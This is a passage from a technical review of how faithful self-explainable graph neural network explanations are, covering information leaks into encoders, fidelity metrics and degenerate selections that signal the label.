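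The strict definitions limit what follows from the theorem. A fall in the predicted probability from 0.981 to 0.980 counts as a change, although few users would care about it. Azzolin and colleagues acknowledge that one can settle for an explanation that is faithful enough and smaller than the whole graph. The theorem allows this, but someone then has to decide how much change to tolerate.

This choice is a particular problem for embeddings trained without labels, because contrastive learning pushes an encoder to give different inputs different embeddings. A method such as USIB, which explains the embedding with a small subgraph, must therefore leave out some of the information the encoder has recorded.

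The theorem need not apply to a self-explainable GNN, because the whole model need not be injective. If the selector returns the O–H bond for both ethanol and methanol, and the encoder receives only that bond, the two molecules get the same output. The carbon chain can then change without affecting the prediction, so a small explanation can be strictly faithful. This requires that the encoder receive nothing else, and GSAT and similar models violate that condition because their open routes let other information reach the encoder.

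### Closing the routes

Azzolin and colleagues turned the routes into four design requirements and checked which ones popular models meet. The table gives the results for GSAT.

| Requirement | What it prevents | Does GSAT meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of exactly zero outside the selection | Messages along hidden edges | No |
| Pooling restricted to the selection | Contributions from leftover nodes | No |
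| Original features as the encoder's input | Node vectors that already mix in the complement | Yes |
| Messages between neighbours only | Shortcuts through a virtual node | Depends on the version |

GISST and RAGE, two other self-explainable GNNs, also neither assign scores of exactly zero nor restrict pooling to the selected subgraph. A model with soft scores can restrict pooling by multiplying each node's vector by the average score of its edges. This reduces the contribution of nodes outside the subgraph but does not always remove it.

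Azzolin and colleagues then added the missing features and measured accuracy and faithfulness. Their faithfulness score combines sufficiency and necessity, and is high only if both are high. The score depends on how the tester alters the graphs, so comparing results within a column is safer than comparing them between columns. BaMS and Motif2 are artificial graphs with planted motifs, and BBBP is a set of molecules labelled by whether they cross the blood–brain barrier. Each cell gives accuracy and then faithfulness, averaged over five runs.

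| Model | BaMS | Motif2 | BBBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSAT | 100 / 35 | 92 / 61 | 79 / 27 |
| GSAT with restricted pooling | 100 / 35 | 92 / 63 | 80 / 33 |
| GSAT with exact zeros | 98 / 21 | 53 / 24 | 71 / 31 |
| GSAT with both | 99 / 24 | 57 / 37 | 73 / 33 |
| RAGE | 96 / 33 | 83 / 64 | 82 / 33 |
| RAGE with restricted pooling | 96 / 33 | 85 / 66 | 84 / 33 |
| RAGE with exact zeros | 97 / 46 | 85 / 65 | 84 / 46 |
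| RAGE with both | 96 / 46 | 83 / 64 | 82 / 43 |

Restricted pooling did not reduce accuracy in these tests and helped GSAT slightly, though the gain on BBBP was within the spread between runs. Azzolin and colleagues set aside two datasets on which a small subgraph may not be a sensible explanation. In the other 15 cases, restricted pooling raised faithfulness in 10 and left it unchanged in four.

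Exact zeros raised RAGE's faithfulness by 13 points on two of the datasets in the table, but on Motif2 they cut GSAT's accuracy from 92% to 53%. GSAT did equally badly on its training data, so the problem was in training rather than generalisation. An edge with a score of exactly zero sends no signal, which makes it hard for gradient-based training to raise the score if the edge should have been included. Azzolin and colleagues conclude that exact zeros need better training techniques.

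They also tested models designed to cope with changes between the training data and later data. The most striking result was for LECI, on handwritten digits with misleading colours. Using exact zeros, restricting pooling and removing the virtual node together raised its accuracy on unfamiliar data from 26% to 75% and its faithfulness from 48 to 61. Closing the routes can improve predictions as well as explanations when the complement contains misleading information.

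The encoder in a model called CIGA can take either the selector's node vectors or the original features as input. Using the original features raised CIGA's faithfulness from 36 to 49 on the same digits but lowered its accuracy from 23% to 13%. Apparently the selector's vectors had carried useful information from outside the selection, and CIGA's selections were not good enough to maintain its accuracy without that information.

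The same changes often did harm on the task of judging the sentiment of film reviews. All three together lowered LECI's faithfulness from 26 to 16. Azzolin and colleagues found that the selectors gave nearly identical scores across the whole graph, and they doubt that a small subgraph determines the label in these data. If none does, forcing a model to rely on a subgraph deprives it of information it needs.

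No version of any model scored above 66 for faithfulness. Azzolin and colleagues infer that stopping leaks into the encoder is not enough, because changing the complement can still make the selector choose a different subgraph. None of the four requirements would stop the choice of subgraph from signalling the label, either.

The study also helps explain why recovering the right motif does not guarantee good predictions on new data. Azzolin and colleagues prove that even when a selector finds exactly the right subgraph, the model's predictions can still depend on the rest of the graph unless the subgraph is also strictly sufficient. For LECI, CIGA and GSAT on three motif datasets, they combined the faithfulness score and the match with the true motif into one number. The models' fit changed less between familiar and unfamiliar data when this number was higher, with a correlation of −0.83.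 The comparison involves very few points, but it supports testing faithfulness as well as motif recovery.

### Counts, absences and "every node has"

Even if a developer closed every route, the encoder could still base its prediction on a property that the selected subgraph satisfies but does not show. Azzolin and colleagues study this problem in *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* by comparing two kinds of explanation.

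A minimal explanation is the smallest subgraph that gets the same label as the full graph. Under ideal conditions, the losses of GSAT and SMGNN both lead to such explanations. A prime implicant, a term from logic, must meet a stricter condition. It must be sufficient in the strong sense, meaning that the label stays the same no matter which missing parts of the graph are put back, and no smaller part of it can be sufficient in this sense.

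Two classifiers that both label a triangle positive can show the difference between a minimal explanation and a prime implicant. The first requires at least one edge, and the second requires every node to have an edge. A single edge with its two end nodes is a minimal explanation for both, because it passes both tests. It is also a prime implicant for the first classifier, but not for the second, because putting back the third node without its edges makes the label negative. Each prime implicant for the second classifier consists of two edges, which together reach all three nodes.

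Azzolin and colleagues prove that whenever the two classifiers agree on a graph, they have the same minimal explanations, which are the graph's single edges if the label is positive and its single nodes if it is negative. Even a user who collected these explanations for every graph on which the classifiers agree couldn't tell which of the two was in use. Prime implicants can distinguish them, as the triangle shows. Azzolin and colleagues also prove that prime implicants collected over all graphs with a given label are at least as informative as minimal explanations.

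The two kinds of explanation agree on tasks where the label is positive whenever the graph contains a certain pattern. Every minimal explanation of a positive graph is then also a prime implicant, because adding the rest of the graph cannot remove the pattern. For example, adding the rest of a molecule cannot remove an –OH group that is already present. These tasks include those with labels defined by a motif, which most research on selectors assumes. On these tasks, a selector that meets the ideal conditions gives an explanation that is sufficient on the strong reading, but the explanation may not be necessary if the graph contains the pattern twice.

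Counts fall outside this class. Suppose a classifier outputs "red" if a graph has more red nodes than blue ones, and a graph has 12 red and 8 blue nodes. A single red node is a minimal explanation, because it is a majority by itself. A prime implicant needs nine red nodes, so that they still outnumber the blue nodes when all eight are added back. Any nine of the twelve red nodes form a prime implicant, so there are 220 of them, and a drawing of one would suggest that the other three red nodes are less important. The sentence "there are more red nodes than blue ones" explains the output better than any of these drawings.

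Even a prime implicant can be uninformative when a prediction depends on something the graph lacks. If a model labels a molecule "not mutagenic" because it has no nitro group, then no part of the molecule has one either. Any single atom therefore gets the same label on its own and keeps it whichever other parts of the molecule are put back. The atom counts as an explanation by both definitions, but a chemist could not tell from it that the label depends on the missing nitro group.

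Prime implicants are also impractical as a general replacement. For the classifier that requires an edge at every node, a prime implicant must cover every node, so it grows with the graph. Finding one involves checking the model's output on all possible subgraphs, whose number doubles with each additional edge.

### A second channel for simple rules

Because of these difficulties, Azzolin and colleagues propose to keep selected subgraphs for motifs and handle other properties separately. Their dual-channel GNN runs two models side by side. One is an ordinary self-explainable GNN such as GSAT. The other ignores the edges and computes

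σ(W Σ x_u),

where x_u is the feature vector of node u, the sum covers all nodes, W is a matrix of weights and σ is the sigmoid function. For graphs with red and blue nodes, the sum is simply the number of each colour, and weights of 1 and −1 express "more red than blue". Training favours a W with few large weights so that people can read it as a rule. A small network then combines the two outputs and learns to disregard a channel it does not need.

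Azzolin and colleagues tested the design on three artificial tasks, then switched off each channel in turn. The table shows the percent accuracy of the version built on GSAT.

| Task | Both channels | Rule channel only | Subgraph channel only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are there more red or blue nodes? | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Are there at least two red nodes and a cycle? | 100 | 50 | 60 |
| Which motif does the graph contain? | 93 | 34 | 93 |

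The model used the right channel each time, and the weights of the rule channel showed the intended rules for the two tasks with red nodes. Plain GSAT was nearly as accurate, at 99%, 99% and 93%, so the main benefit here is a clearer explanation.

The version built on SMGNN was also more accurate than plain SMGNN on three of four sets of unfamiliar graphs. On the task with red nodes and a cycle, accuracy rose from 55% to 93% on one set of altered graphs and from 75% to 98% on another. On the motif task, it rose from 65% to 82% on one set but fell from 62% to 43% on the other.

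On five real datasets, accuracy changed by no more than about two points in either direction. The choice of channel is more informative. For film reviews converted to graphs, the versions built on GSAT and SMGNN relied on the rule channel alone and did about as well as the plain models. The words were enough for the prediction without the connections between them, so a highlighted subgraph for such a review would wrongly suggest that its structure mattered. On AIDS, a dataset of molecules, a simple rule about the number of atoms is enough for a perfect score.

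The rule channel can express only properties that depend on totals of node features, so it cannot express "every node has an edge", one of the examples that motivated the design, unless the features already record each node's connections. The subgraph channel also retains any leaks in the model it is built on. On the task with red nodes and a cycle, the subgraph channel's accuracy was 60%, with a standard deviation of 20 points. These figures would fit ten runs if the channel solved the whole task in two and performed at chance in the other eight. If so, the encoder in those two runs could both count red nodes and recognise the cycle, but a highlighted cycle would not have shown the counting.

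## How is faithfulness measured, and what do the tests assume?

A faithfulness score depends on what the tester alters in the graph and which output the tester records. Any alteration changes an injective network's output at least slightly, so the test needs to measure how much the output changes, not just whether it does.

### From probabilities to a score

Suppose a model gives the label "soluble" a probability of 0.90 on a whole molecule, 0.85 on the selected subgraph alone and 0.60 on the complement alone. Let P be the probability of the label that the model predicted from the full graph. The two most common metrics are

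Fid− = |P(G) − P(S)| and Fid+ = |P(G) − P(C)|,

where G is the full graph, S the selected subgraph and C its complement. Here Fid− is 0.05 and Fid+ is 0.30. A low Fid− means that the subgraph is close to sufficient, and a high Fid+ means that the model needs it.

Some researchers measure only whether the predicted label is correct and ignore the probability. *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* (Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues, 2023) defines both metrics this way. With two labels, all three probabilities in the example lead to "soluble", so Fid− and Fid+ are both zero. The subgraph now looks perfectly sufficient and completely unnecessary, although the model and the explanation have not changed.

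The randomised versions, RFid− and RFid+, delete only some of the edges:

RFid = E[ |P(G) − P(G′)| ],

where E is an average over random draws of the altered graph G′. For RFid−, the tester deletes each edge of the complement with a fixed probability. For RFid+, the tester does the same to the edges of the selected subgraph.

In their 2025 study of faithfulness, Azzolin and colleagues fit these metrics into one template,

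Suf = E[ d(G, G′) ] with S unchanged, and Nec = E[ d(G, G′) ] with C unchanged,

where d is a distance between the model's outputs on the two graphs. Their own version of Suf swaps the complement for that of another graph, and may also delete some of its edges at random. Their version of Nec deletes a fixed number of edges from the selected subgraph.

They rescale the results to exp(−Suf) and 1 − exp(−Nec), so that higher is better for both, and take the harmonic mean as the faithfulness score. Suppose d adds up the changes in the probabilities of both labels, and the tester makes only the two removals in the example. Suf is then 0.10 and Nec is 0.60, which rescale to 0.90 and 0.45, giving a faithfulness score of 0.60. The highest possible score with this distance is 0.93, because the two changes can't add up to more than 2.

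Counterfactual fidelity measures how much the prediction changes when the edge scores are altered but the graph is not. A larger change is taken to indicate a more faithful explanation. Chen and colleagues, for example, tested GSAT this way with random scores. Azzolin and colleagues (2026) note that the test needs the raw edge scores, which an outside auditor may not have.

### One explanation, opposite scores

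Take the earlier graph with 12 red and 8 blue nodes, which the classifier labels by majority colour, and suppose the explanation is a single red node.

- Fid− is 0, which is perfect, because a red node alone is still a red majority.
- RFid− is also 0, because the classifier ignores edges.
- Suf with swapped complements is poor. If half of the other graphs have a blue majority, about half of the swaps change the answer.
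- Fid+ is 0, the worst possible value, because 11 red nodes still outnumber 8 blue ones.

Azzolin and colleagues prove that two versions of the same metric can differ by the full range of the scale. If every alteration tested leaves the output unchanged, the explanation gets perfect sufficiency. But if even one other graph contains the same explanation and gets the opposite output, testing with only that graph gives the worst possible sufficiency. The proof for necessity is similar.

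The score also depends on which model output the metric compares. Suppose a model assigns three labels probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0 before an alteration, and 0.6, 0 and 0.4 after it. The probability of the predicted label is unchanged, so Fid− is zero, but the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities, which some metrics use, is infinite.

Azzolin and colleagues also compared three models on Motif2. The table gives rescaled sufficiency in percent, averaged over five runs. Graphs are "familiar" if they resemble the training data and "unfamiliar" otherwise.

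| Model | Familiar, swaps and deletions | Familiar, deletions only | Unfamiliar, swaps and deletions | Unfamiliar, deletions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LECI | 81 | 82 | 83 | 88 |
| GSAT | 78 | 84 | 76 | 79 |
| CIGA | 65 | 73 | 85 | 86 |

When the tester stops swapping complements, GSAT overtakes LECI on familiar graphs and LECI overtakes CIGA on unfamiliar ones. These reversals are weak evidence, because the margins are two or three points and the spread between runs was up to nine. The largest change, CIGA's rise from 65 to 85, came from using different graphs rather than a different kind of alteration. The theorem shows how far apart two versions can be, but in this test they never differed by more than eight points on the same graphs.

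The theorem matters more when someone has a reason to choose a test that will give high scores. Azzolin and colleagues give the example of a bank that must certify the explanations it gives customers. If the bank does not disclose how it altered the graphs, its customers cannot tell what a high score means.

### Padding an explanation with irrelevant edges

A good necessity score should fall when an explanation includes edges that the model does not use. Azzolin and colleagues prove that Fid+ and RFid+ do not. Suppose an explanation contains two edges that affect the output, plus padding edges that do not. Fid+ deletes the whole explanation, so the padding does not change the score. If RFid+ deletes each edge with a probability of 0.3, it deletes at least one of the two relevant edges in 51% of draws, however much padding there is.

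Deleting a fixed number of edges solves this. Deleting three edges at random has a 90% chance of removing at least one of the two relevant edges if the explanation has 5 edges, 53% if it has 10 and 19% if it has 30.

The number of edges deleted from an explanation must not depend on the graph being tested. Azzolin and colleagues describe an explanation with two edges, only one of which is relevant. Suppose the number of deletions is 10% of the graph's edge count. In a graph with 10 edges, the tester deletes one edge of the explanation, which is the relevant one half the time. In a graph with 20 edges, the tester deletes both, so the score changes even though the explanation is the same. They therefore base the number of deletions on the average graph size in the dataset.

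In a comparison of the two approaches on GSAT's explanations for Motif2, enlarging the explanation from the top 30% of edges to the top 90% raised RFid+ only from 18 to 21 but lowered Nec from 54 to 34. Part of that fall comes from the settings. The number of edges deleted was 30% of the edge count of the average graph, enough to delete all of the smaller explanation in a typical graph but only a third of the larger one.

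### Graphs unlike the training data

A network trained on BA-2Motifs has never processed a house motif without a base graph. If it predicts "cycle" when a tester removes the base, it may still rely on the house in complete graphs, and the prediction may have changed only because the input was unfamiliar. Fid+ can mislead in the opposite direction, because a large drop may mean that the model depends on the deleted edges or that it handles any damaged graph badly. Azzolin and colleagues point out that an auditor without access to the model or the data distribution can't tell these cases apart.

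*What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* (Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni, 2026) lists three proposed remedies. Each one changes what the score measures.

Robust fidelity, the source of RFid− and RFid+, deletes edges at random. Deleting only a few keeps the altered graph closer to the training data, but RFid− then tests whether the prediction survives partial rather than complete removal of the complement. As with GSAT's random draws, the remaining edges may be enough for a model to recognise a tree-shaped base. The explanation could then get a good RFid− score even if it leaves out a tree that the model relies on.

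F-Fidelity (2025) fine-tunes the model for the evaluation so that altered graphs are closer to its training data. The score then describes the fine-tuned model, so it is a good guide to the original only if fine-tuning has not changed which edges the model relies on.

Retraining the model after removing edges, as in GInX-Eval, shows whether the rest of the graph lacks the information in those edges, not whether the original model used it. Suppose either the tree base or the house motif is enough to predict the label, and the original model relies on the tree base. If the tester removes the trees, the retrained model can learn to recognise houses and do just as well. The trees will then seem unimportant, although the original model depended on them.

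### Replacing messages with noise

*NICE* (Luo, Yin and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the problem to masking itself. A mask of 0.25 shrinks the message (3, 4), of length 5, to (0.75, 1), of length 1.25. This reduces the message's influence, but it also makes the total signal weaker than the later layers normally receive, and the effect builds up from layer to layer. When the prediction changes, the tester cannot tell whether the missing information or the weaker signal caused it.

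Their alternative replaces a message m with

√ρ · m + √(1 − ρ) · ε,

where ε is a random vector of the same length as m and ρ is a number between 0 and 1. At ρ = 1 the message is intact, and at ρ = 0 it is pure noise. Because ε points in a random direction, the average squared length of the result is the same as that of m at every setting.

Luo and colleagues developed this mainly to construct explanations, but they also compared it with masking on two tasks about rings in molecules. They applied each method with the annotated edges as the explanation, and then with a random set of edges of the same size. The table shows how much support the original prediction lost, on a normalised scale where lower is better.

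| Task | Method | Annotated edges | Random edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rings-Count | Masking | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| Rings-Count | Noise | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Rings-Max | Masking | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| Rings-Max | Noise | 0.14 | 0.13 |

On Rings-Count, masking did about as much damage when the explanation was the annotated rings as when it was random. We would expect this if most of the damage came from the masked input being unusual, although the network may also have relied on something other than the annotated rings.

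Noise did much less damage, which Luo and colleagues count as an improvement. But the small gap between the last two columns is a concern for a test of faithfulness. On Rings-Max, the prediction was preserved about equally well whether the explanation was the annotated edges or random ones, so this comparison gives no evidence that the method can distinguish a good explanation from a poor one.

Noise also changes what the test measures. Deleting a message removes information, while adding noise to it supplies false information, and one may disrupt a model more than the other. Noise can also introduce values that never occurred in training. For example, if the network's layers normally produce only positive numbers, a random vector will usually contain negative ones.

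The formula preserves the length of each message, but not the length of their sum. Sixteen identical messages of length 1 add up to a vector of length 16, while sixteen that point in random directions typically add up to a vector of length about 4. Luo and colleagues still found that the messages in later layers stayed closer to their normal size with noise than with masking.

### Deleting an edge or silencing its message

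Even completely removing a connection can mean two things. Suppose a node receives the messages 3, 6 and 9 from three neighbours, and the network averages them to 6. A tester then removes the connections that carry 3 and 6.

Deleting the two connections from the graph raises the value the node receives to 9, because the network then averages over only the remaining message, whose weight rises from 1/3 to 1. Setting the two messages to zero instead lowers the value to 3, because the remaining message keeps its weight of 1/3.

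Di Mauro and colleagues prove that the two methods agree on a network if adding a message of zero does not change the combined result and the weight of each message does not depend on which other edges exist. GIN meets both conditions because it adds up its messages. GCN and GATv2 fail the second, because GCN weights messages by how many edges the nodes have and GATv2 uses attention to divide a fixed total weight among a node's neighbours.

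To test whether this matters in practice, they ranked edges with integrated gradients, which gradually turns up the edges from zero to full strength and adds up how strongly the output responds to each one. They made one ranking by turning up the edges before the network calculated its weights, which corresponds to deletion, and another by turning up the messages afterwards, which corresponds to silencing. They then scored both rankings with both methods of removal. The score measures how far the predicted label's logit (its output before conversion to a probability) falls as they remove the top-ranked 10% to 50% of edges.

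They trained 40 models for each combination of dataset and network. For GIN, the two methods of removal agreed to within 0.00001, as the proof predicts. For GCN and GATv2, the comparison between the two rankings depended on the method of removal in 10 of 11 combinations. In nine of those 10, each ranking scored higher under its matching method. The table gives four examples, in which a positive number means that the matching ranking scored higher.

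| Dataset and network | Lead of the deletion ranking when the tester deletes | Lead of the silencing ranking when the tester silences |
|---|---|---|
| BA-MultiShapes, GCN | 1.49 | 1.63 |
| BACE, GATv2 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Synth-Dist, GCN | −0.11 | 1.24 |
| BA-2Motifs, GCN | −0.55 | 0.29 |

In the first two rows, a tester could make either ranking win by choosing how to remove edges. On Synth-Dist, where the label depends on the distance between two house motifs, the silencing ranking won under both removal methods, but by a much larger margin when the tester silenced messages. BA-2Motifs was the only combination without a clear effect, and an effect appeared even there when Di Mauro and colleagues measured the probability of the label instead of the logit, or when they removed both directions of an edge together.

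These rankings came mainly from integrated gradients, and none came from a selector trained with its encoder. In an exploratory check with GNNExplainer, the same ranking scored differently under the two methods in seven of the 11 combinations. But GNNExplainer often produced quite different rankings when Di Mauro and colleagues restarted it on the same graph, so the check is only weak evidence of how GNNExplainer behaves in general.

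Many of the GSAT results in earlier sections used GIN, but the ambiguity remains because GSAT also has a selector. Deleting an edge removes it from both the selector's pass and the encoder's, but if a tester silences a message only in the encoder, the edge scores still come from the complete graph. The two methods can therefore give different outputs even with GIN, unless the tester silences the message in both passes.

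The right method depends on the question. A chemist who wants to know whether a bond matters to the prediction should delete the bond, although the result may not be a possible molecule. A developer who wants to know whether the network uses the message sent along the bond should silence the message, although this can also produce calculations that never occurred in training. Di Mauro and colleagues recommend reporting the removal method along with the score, and trying both methods if the question does not settle the choice.

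### Comparing with a random subgraph

A Fid+ of 0.50 means little if deleting any subgraph of the same size has the same effect. In 2023, Christiansen and colleagues used this comparison to audit self-explainable GNNs. They tested GISST, which scores edges and features, and ProtGNN and two versions of PIGNN (P and T), which compare the input with learned examples called prototypes. The table shows some of their results, with metrics based on whether the predicted label is correct.

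| Model and dataset | Fid−, explanation | Fid−, random | Fid+, explanation | Fid+, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGNN+P, BBBP | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| GISST, BBBP | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| GISST, BA-2Motifs | 0.14 | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| PIGNN+T, BA-2Motifs | 0.21 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| PIGNN+P, BA-2Motifs | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.50 |

PIGNN+P did better than random on both metrics for BBBP. On BA-2Motifs it did worse than random on both, even though it classified every graph correctly. Deleting its explanation almost never made an answer wrong, while deleting a random subgraph made half of the answers wrong. PIGNN+T had the highest Fid+ in the audit, at 0.58, but random subgraphs of the same size reached 0.56.

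The random scores for PIGNN+P on BA-2Motifs are also a sign of the out-of-distribution problem. Both were 0.50, with no measurable variation between runs. This would happen if the model gave every damaged graph the same label, which is right for half of a balanced dataset.

Christiansen and colleagues suggest that the prototype models lose faithfulness when they translate a match with a prototype into a subgraph. They left the causes in other models to later work. A 2025 study by Azzolin and colleagues found a likely cause for GISST, which is that information from outside the selected subgraph can reach its prediction. The audit by Christiansen and colleagues was small and preliminary, and it did not include GSAT.

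In *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026) compare explanations with random edges in a benchmark of supervised networks, encoders trained without labels and large pre-trained graph models. For each node, they select the 10% of nearby edges to which the prediction is most sensitive, as measured by its gradient. They combine the two fidelity metrics by taking the harmonic mean of Fid+ and 1 − Fid−, then subtract the score of random edges.

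In the example at the start of this section, the harmonic mean of 0.30 and 0.95 is 0.46. If a random subgraph of the same size had a Fid+ of 0.25 and a Fid− of 0.10, it would score 0.39, only about 0.07 less than the explanation.

Averaged over eight datasets, the lead was 31 points for a pre-trained model called GFT, 27 for GraphSAGE and 24 for another pre-trained model, GIT. The other five methods led by 14 points or less. They included BGRL and GraphMAE, whose encoders learn without labels. The leads varied widely between datasets. GraphMAE, for example, led by 25 points on one and by 1 on another.

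Guo and colleagues tested gradients on predictions about single nodes, so their figures do not show how well a trained selector would do. A small lead over random choice could mean that the gradients picked the wrong edges, or that the model's evidence is spread so widely that no 10% of the edges could do much better.

A random subgraph of the same size as the explanation is an imperfect control. Randomly chosen edges tend to be scattered, so deleting them can break a graph into more pieces than deleting one compact group. The control graphs may then be less like the model's training data than the graphs used to test the explanation, which would make the explanation look more sufficient and less necessary than it is. A random connected subgraph would be a closer match for a connected explanation.

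The metrics also need testing. According to Azzolin and colleagues, researchers have usually compared the metrics' scores with annotated subgraphs, or made explanations more and more random and checked whether the scores changed accordingly. Neither check shows whether a metric would reject an explanation known to be unfaithful. When Azzolin and colleagues tested this in 2026, several of the metrics described here often failed to reject such explanations.

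## Can a model predict well while its selected subgraph explains nothing?

A selected subgraph can indicate the model's answer without showing how the model reached it. Azzolin and colleagues (2026) call such a subgraph a degenerate explanation and prove that GSAT, SMGNN and several similar models can produce one while predicting perfectly. The selector processes the whole graph, so it can compute the label and select a subgraph that indicates it. The encoder and its head then only have to identify that subgraph.

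### Earlier cases in text and images

The problem first came up in research on text. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2019) describes a selector that picks the first word of a text if the label is negative and the last word if it is positive. A predictor that receives only this word can get every label right by checking whether it was first or last. The one-word rationale is sufficient for the prediction, but it doesn't explain why the text has that label.

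They also produced the problem in practice. When they gave the selector a predicted label as an extra input, the predictor reached 87.0% accuracy on descriptions of a beer's appearance using about eight selected words, nearly matching the 87.1% it reached with the full text. But a separate predictor trained on the words left out reached 85.8%. When the words were selected at random instead, a predictor trained on the rest reached 83.1%, so the selector left out at least as much useful information as a random choice would.

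*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) reports a more extreme case in images. L2X, which trains a selector and a predictor together, classified 96.0% of handwritten digits correctly from a single pixel of each image, compared with 97.8% for a model that received all 784 pixels. The brightness of one pixel can't distinguish ten digits, so the information must have come from the pixel's position.

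Jethani and colleagues prove that the training objective favors selections that predict well but explain nothing. Their Lemma 1 assumes that the input determines the label, that there are at least as many input features as labels, and that the penalty rises with the number of selected features. Under these assumptions, the best solution selects at most one feature per input.

An explanation can also be partly degenerate. Suppose a blood test for heart damage determines whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray is the better guide to a patient's risk. A selector can use the blood test to choose between them, then pass only the chosen one to the predictor. The predictor can infer the blood test result from which one it receives, so the explanation omits a test that affected every prediction. On three artificial datasets with such a feature, methods that trained the selector and predictor together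 selected the feature only 24% to 62% of the time.

### More red nodes or more blue?

Azzolin and colleagues built a dataset called RBGV as a graph version of the problem. Each graph contains red and blue nodes connected at random, plus one green node and one violet node with no connections. The label is "blue" if blue nodes outnumber red ones and "red" otherwise. Every graph has a green and a violet node, so their presence carries no information about the label.

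Suppose a graph has three red nodes, two blue nodes, one green node and one violet node. The selector counts the colours, then selects the violet node if blue outnumbers red and the green node otherwise. Here it selects the green node. The encoder receives only that node, and the prediction head always outputs "red" for green and "blue" for violet. The model is right about every graph, but a user who looks at the drawing would conclude that it does not use the red and blue nodes.

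Keeping the complement out of the encoder doesn't help here, because the encoder already receives only the green node. The whole model's output still depends on five nodes that the drawing leaves out.

The explanation is also stable, because the selector keeps choosing the green node until blue nodes outnumber red ones. A second model that swapped the roles of green and violet would make the same predictions but give the opposite explanation for every graph.

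For this to work, the count has to reach the green node. If the selector only passed messages between neighbours, an isolated node would receive none, and its score would be the same in every graph. Azzolin and colleagues used a network that also adds up the vectors of all nodes and gives the total to each one. Without such a step, a selector can signal only through nodes close enough to receive the relevant information, which is less restrictive in a small molecule than in a large graph.

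### The anchor-set theorem

An anchor set is a set of nodes, one for each label, that all appear in every graph. The green and violet nodes form one. The theorem of Azzolin and colleagues covers GSAT, CAL, GMT-lin, SMGNN and LRI, a method that uses GSAT's loss. If the data have an anchor set, each of these models can reach the lowest possible expected loss by selecting the anchor node that stands for the correct label. The theorem assumes that:

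- the graph determines the label, with no noise;
- the selector gives each node one of only two scores, which are r and 1 for GSAT, LRI and GMT-lin, and 0 and 1 for SMGNN and CAL;
- the selector always selects at least one node.

The proof adds up the terms of each loss. The prediction loss is zero because the head is always right. Selecting the green node alone adds 0.36 nats to GSAT's KL term at r = 0.7.

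More informative explanations incur larger penalties. Two red nodes guarantee the label whichever other nodes a tester puts back, because two blue nodes can only produce a tie, but they incur a penalty of 0.71 nats. For all five red and blue nodes, the penalty is 1.78 nats. SMGNN's size penalty ranks the three explanations in the same order. A single red node incurs the same penalty as the green one, so the loss does not favor either.

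CAL has no size penalty, but it can give the "trivial" part of every graph an embedding of zero. Its classifier for that part then assigns equal probabilities to all labels, as its loss requires. Mixing in the trivial part of another graph changes nothing, and all three of CAL's losses reach zero.

An extended version of the theorem applies even when no node appears in every graph. It requires only that a collection of subgraphs can be divided among the labels so that each graph contains at least one subgraph assigned to its own label. If these subgraphs are no larger than the true explanation, selecting them gives a loss at least as low as selecting the true explanation. For example, most organic molecules contain both carbon and hydrogen. A selector could signal one label with a carbon atom and the other with a hydrogen atom, which gives a lower loss than highlighting the three atoms of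 a nitro group.

The theorem does not apply to DIR, because DIR always selects a fixed share of the graph. For the models it covers, the theorem shows that a degenerate solution exists, but it does not show that training will find it.

### Why the true subgraph is not the only optimum

In support of GSAT, Miao and colleagues had already proved that, under their assumptions, the subgraph that determines the label maximises the information bottleneck objective. Neither paper explains how this result fits with the anchor-set theorem, so the derivation below is an inference from Miao and colleagues' proof, not a published result.

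Let G be the graph, Y the label and G_S the selected subgraph. In that proof, the true subgraph is optimal because it makes both I(G; Y | G_S) and I(G; G_S | Y) zero. Suppose the labels have no noise, and the selector selects the green node whenever the label is "red" and the violet node whenever it is "blue".

- The selection reveals the label, so the rest of the graph adds no information about the label, and I(G; Y | G_S) = 0.
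- The label reveals the selection, so the selection adds no information about the graph beyond the label, and I(G; G_S | Y) = 0.

The colour code therefore reaches the same maximum as the true subgraph: 0.69(1 − β) nats when the two labels are equally common. So does any selection that corresponds one-to-one with the label, because mutual information measures how well the selection predicts the label, regardless of why they are related.

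When several subgraphs can cause the same label, the code scores higher on the objective than the true subgraph. Suppose half of all molecules are soluble, half of them because of an –OH group and half because of an –NH2 group, while all the insoluble molecules share one group. Showing the actual group reveals which kind of soluble molecule it is, which adds 0.35 nats of information about the graph beyond the label and lowers the objective by 0.35β. A code with one symbol per label avoids this penalty.

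Miao and colleagues' theorem still gives reason to doubt that the selector will choose a base that merely tends to occur with a motif, but it doesn't rule out a selector that predicts the label first and then chooses a subgraph to match.

### The Extension Sufficiency Test

To detect degenerate explanations, Azzolin and colleagues propose the Extension Sufficiency Test (EST). The tester keeps the selected subgraph R, puts back some of the rest of the graph and reruns the whole model, including the selector. The score is the largest change in the output:

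EST(R, G) = max over R ⊆ G′ ⊆ G of d(f(G), f(G′)),

where G′ is any graph that contains R and is itself part of G, and d is a distance between outputs. A score of zero means that the explanation is sufficient on the strong reading.

In the example, a tester can keep the green node and remove two red nodes. One red node and two blue nodes remain, so the selector switches to violet and the prediction changes to "blue". EST therefore rejects the green node as an explanation. Several of the older metrics accept it:

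- Fid− runs the model on the green node alone. With no red or blue nodes to count, there is a tie, and the model still answers "red".
- Fid+ removes the green node. The selector can no longer send its usual signal, so the head gives both labels a probability of 0.5, and the green node seems necessary.
- RFid− deletes edges, which doesn't affect the count.
- Suf, in the version used for these tests, swaps in the complement of another graph with the same label, so the count gives the same answer as before.

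The violet node does fail the Fid− test. Given only that node, the model again produces a tie and outputs "red" instead of its original "blue".

Tests of necessity such as Fid+ are generally poorly suited to this problem. The prediction head depends on the signal, so removing the signal disrupts the output even when the signal is of little use to a reader.

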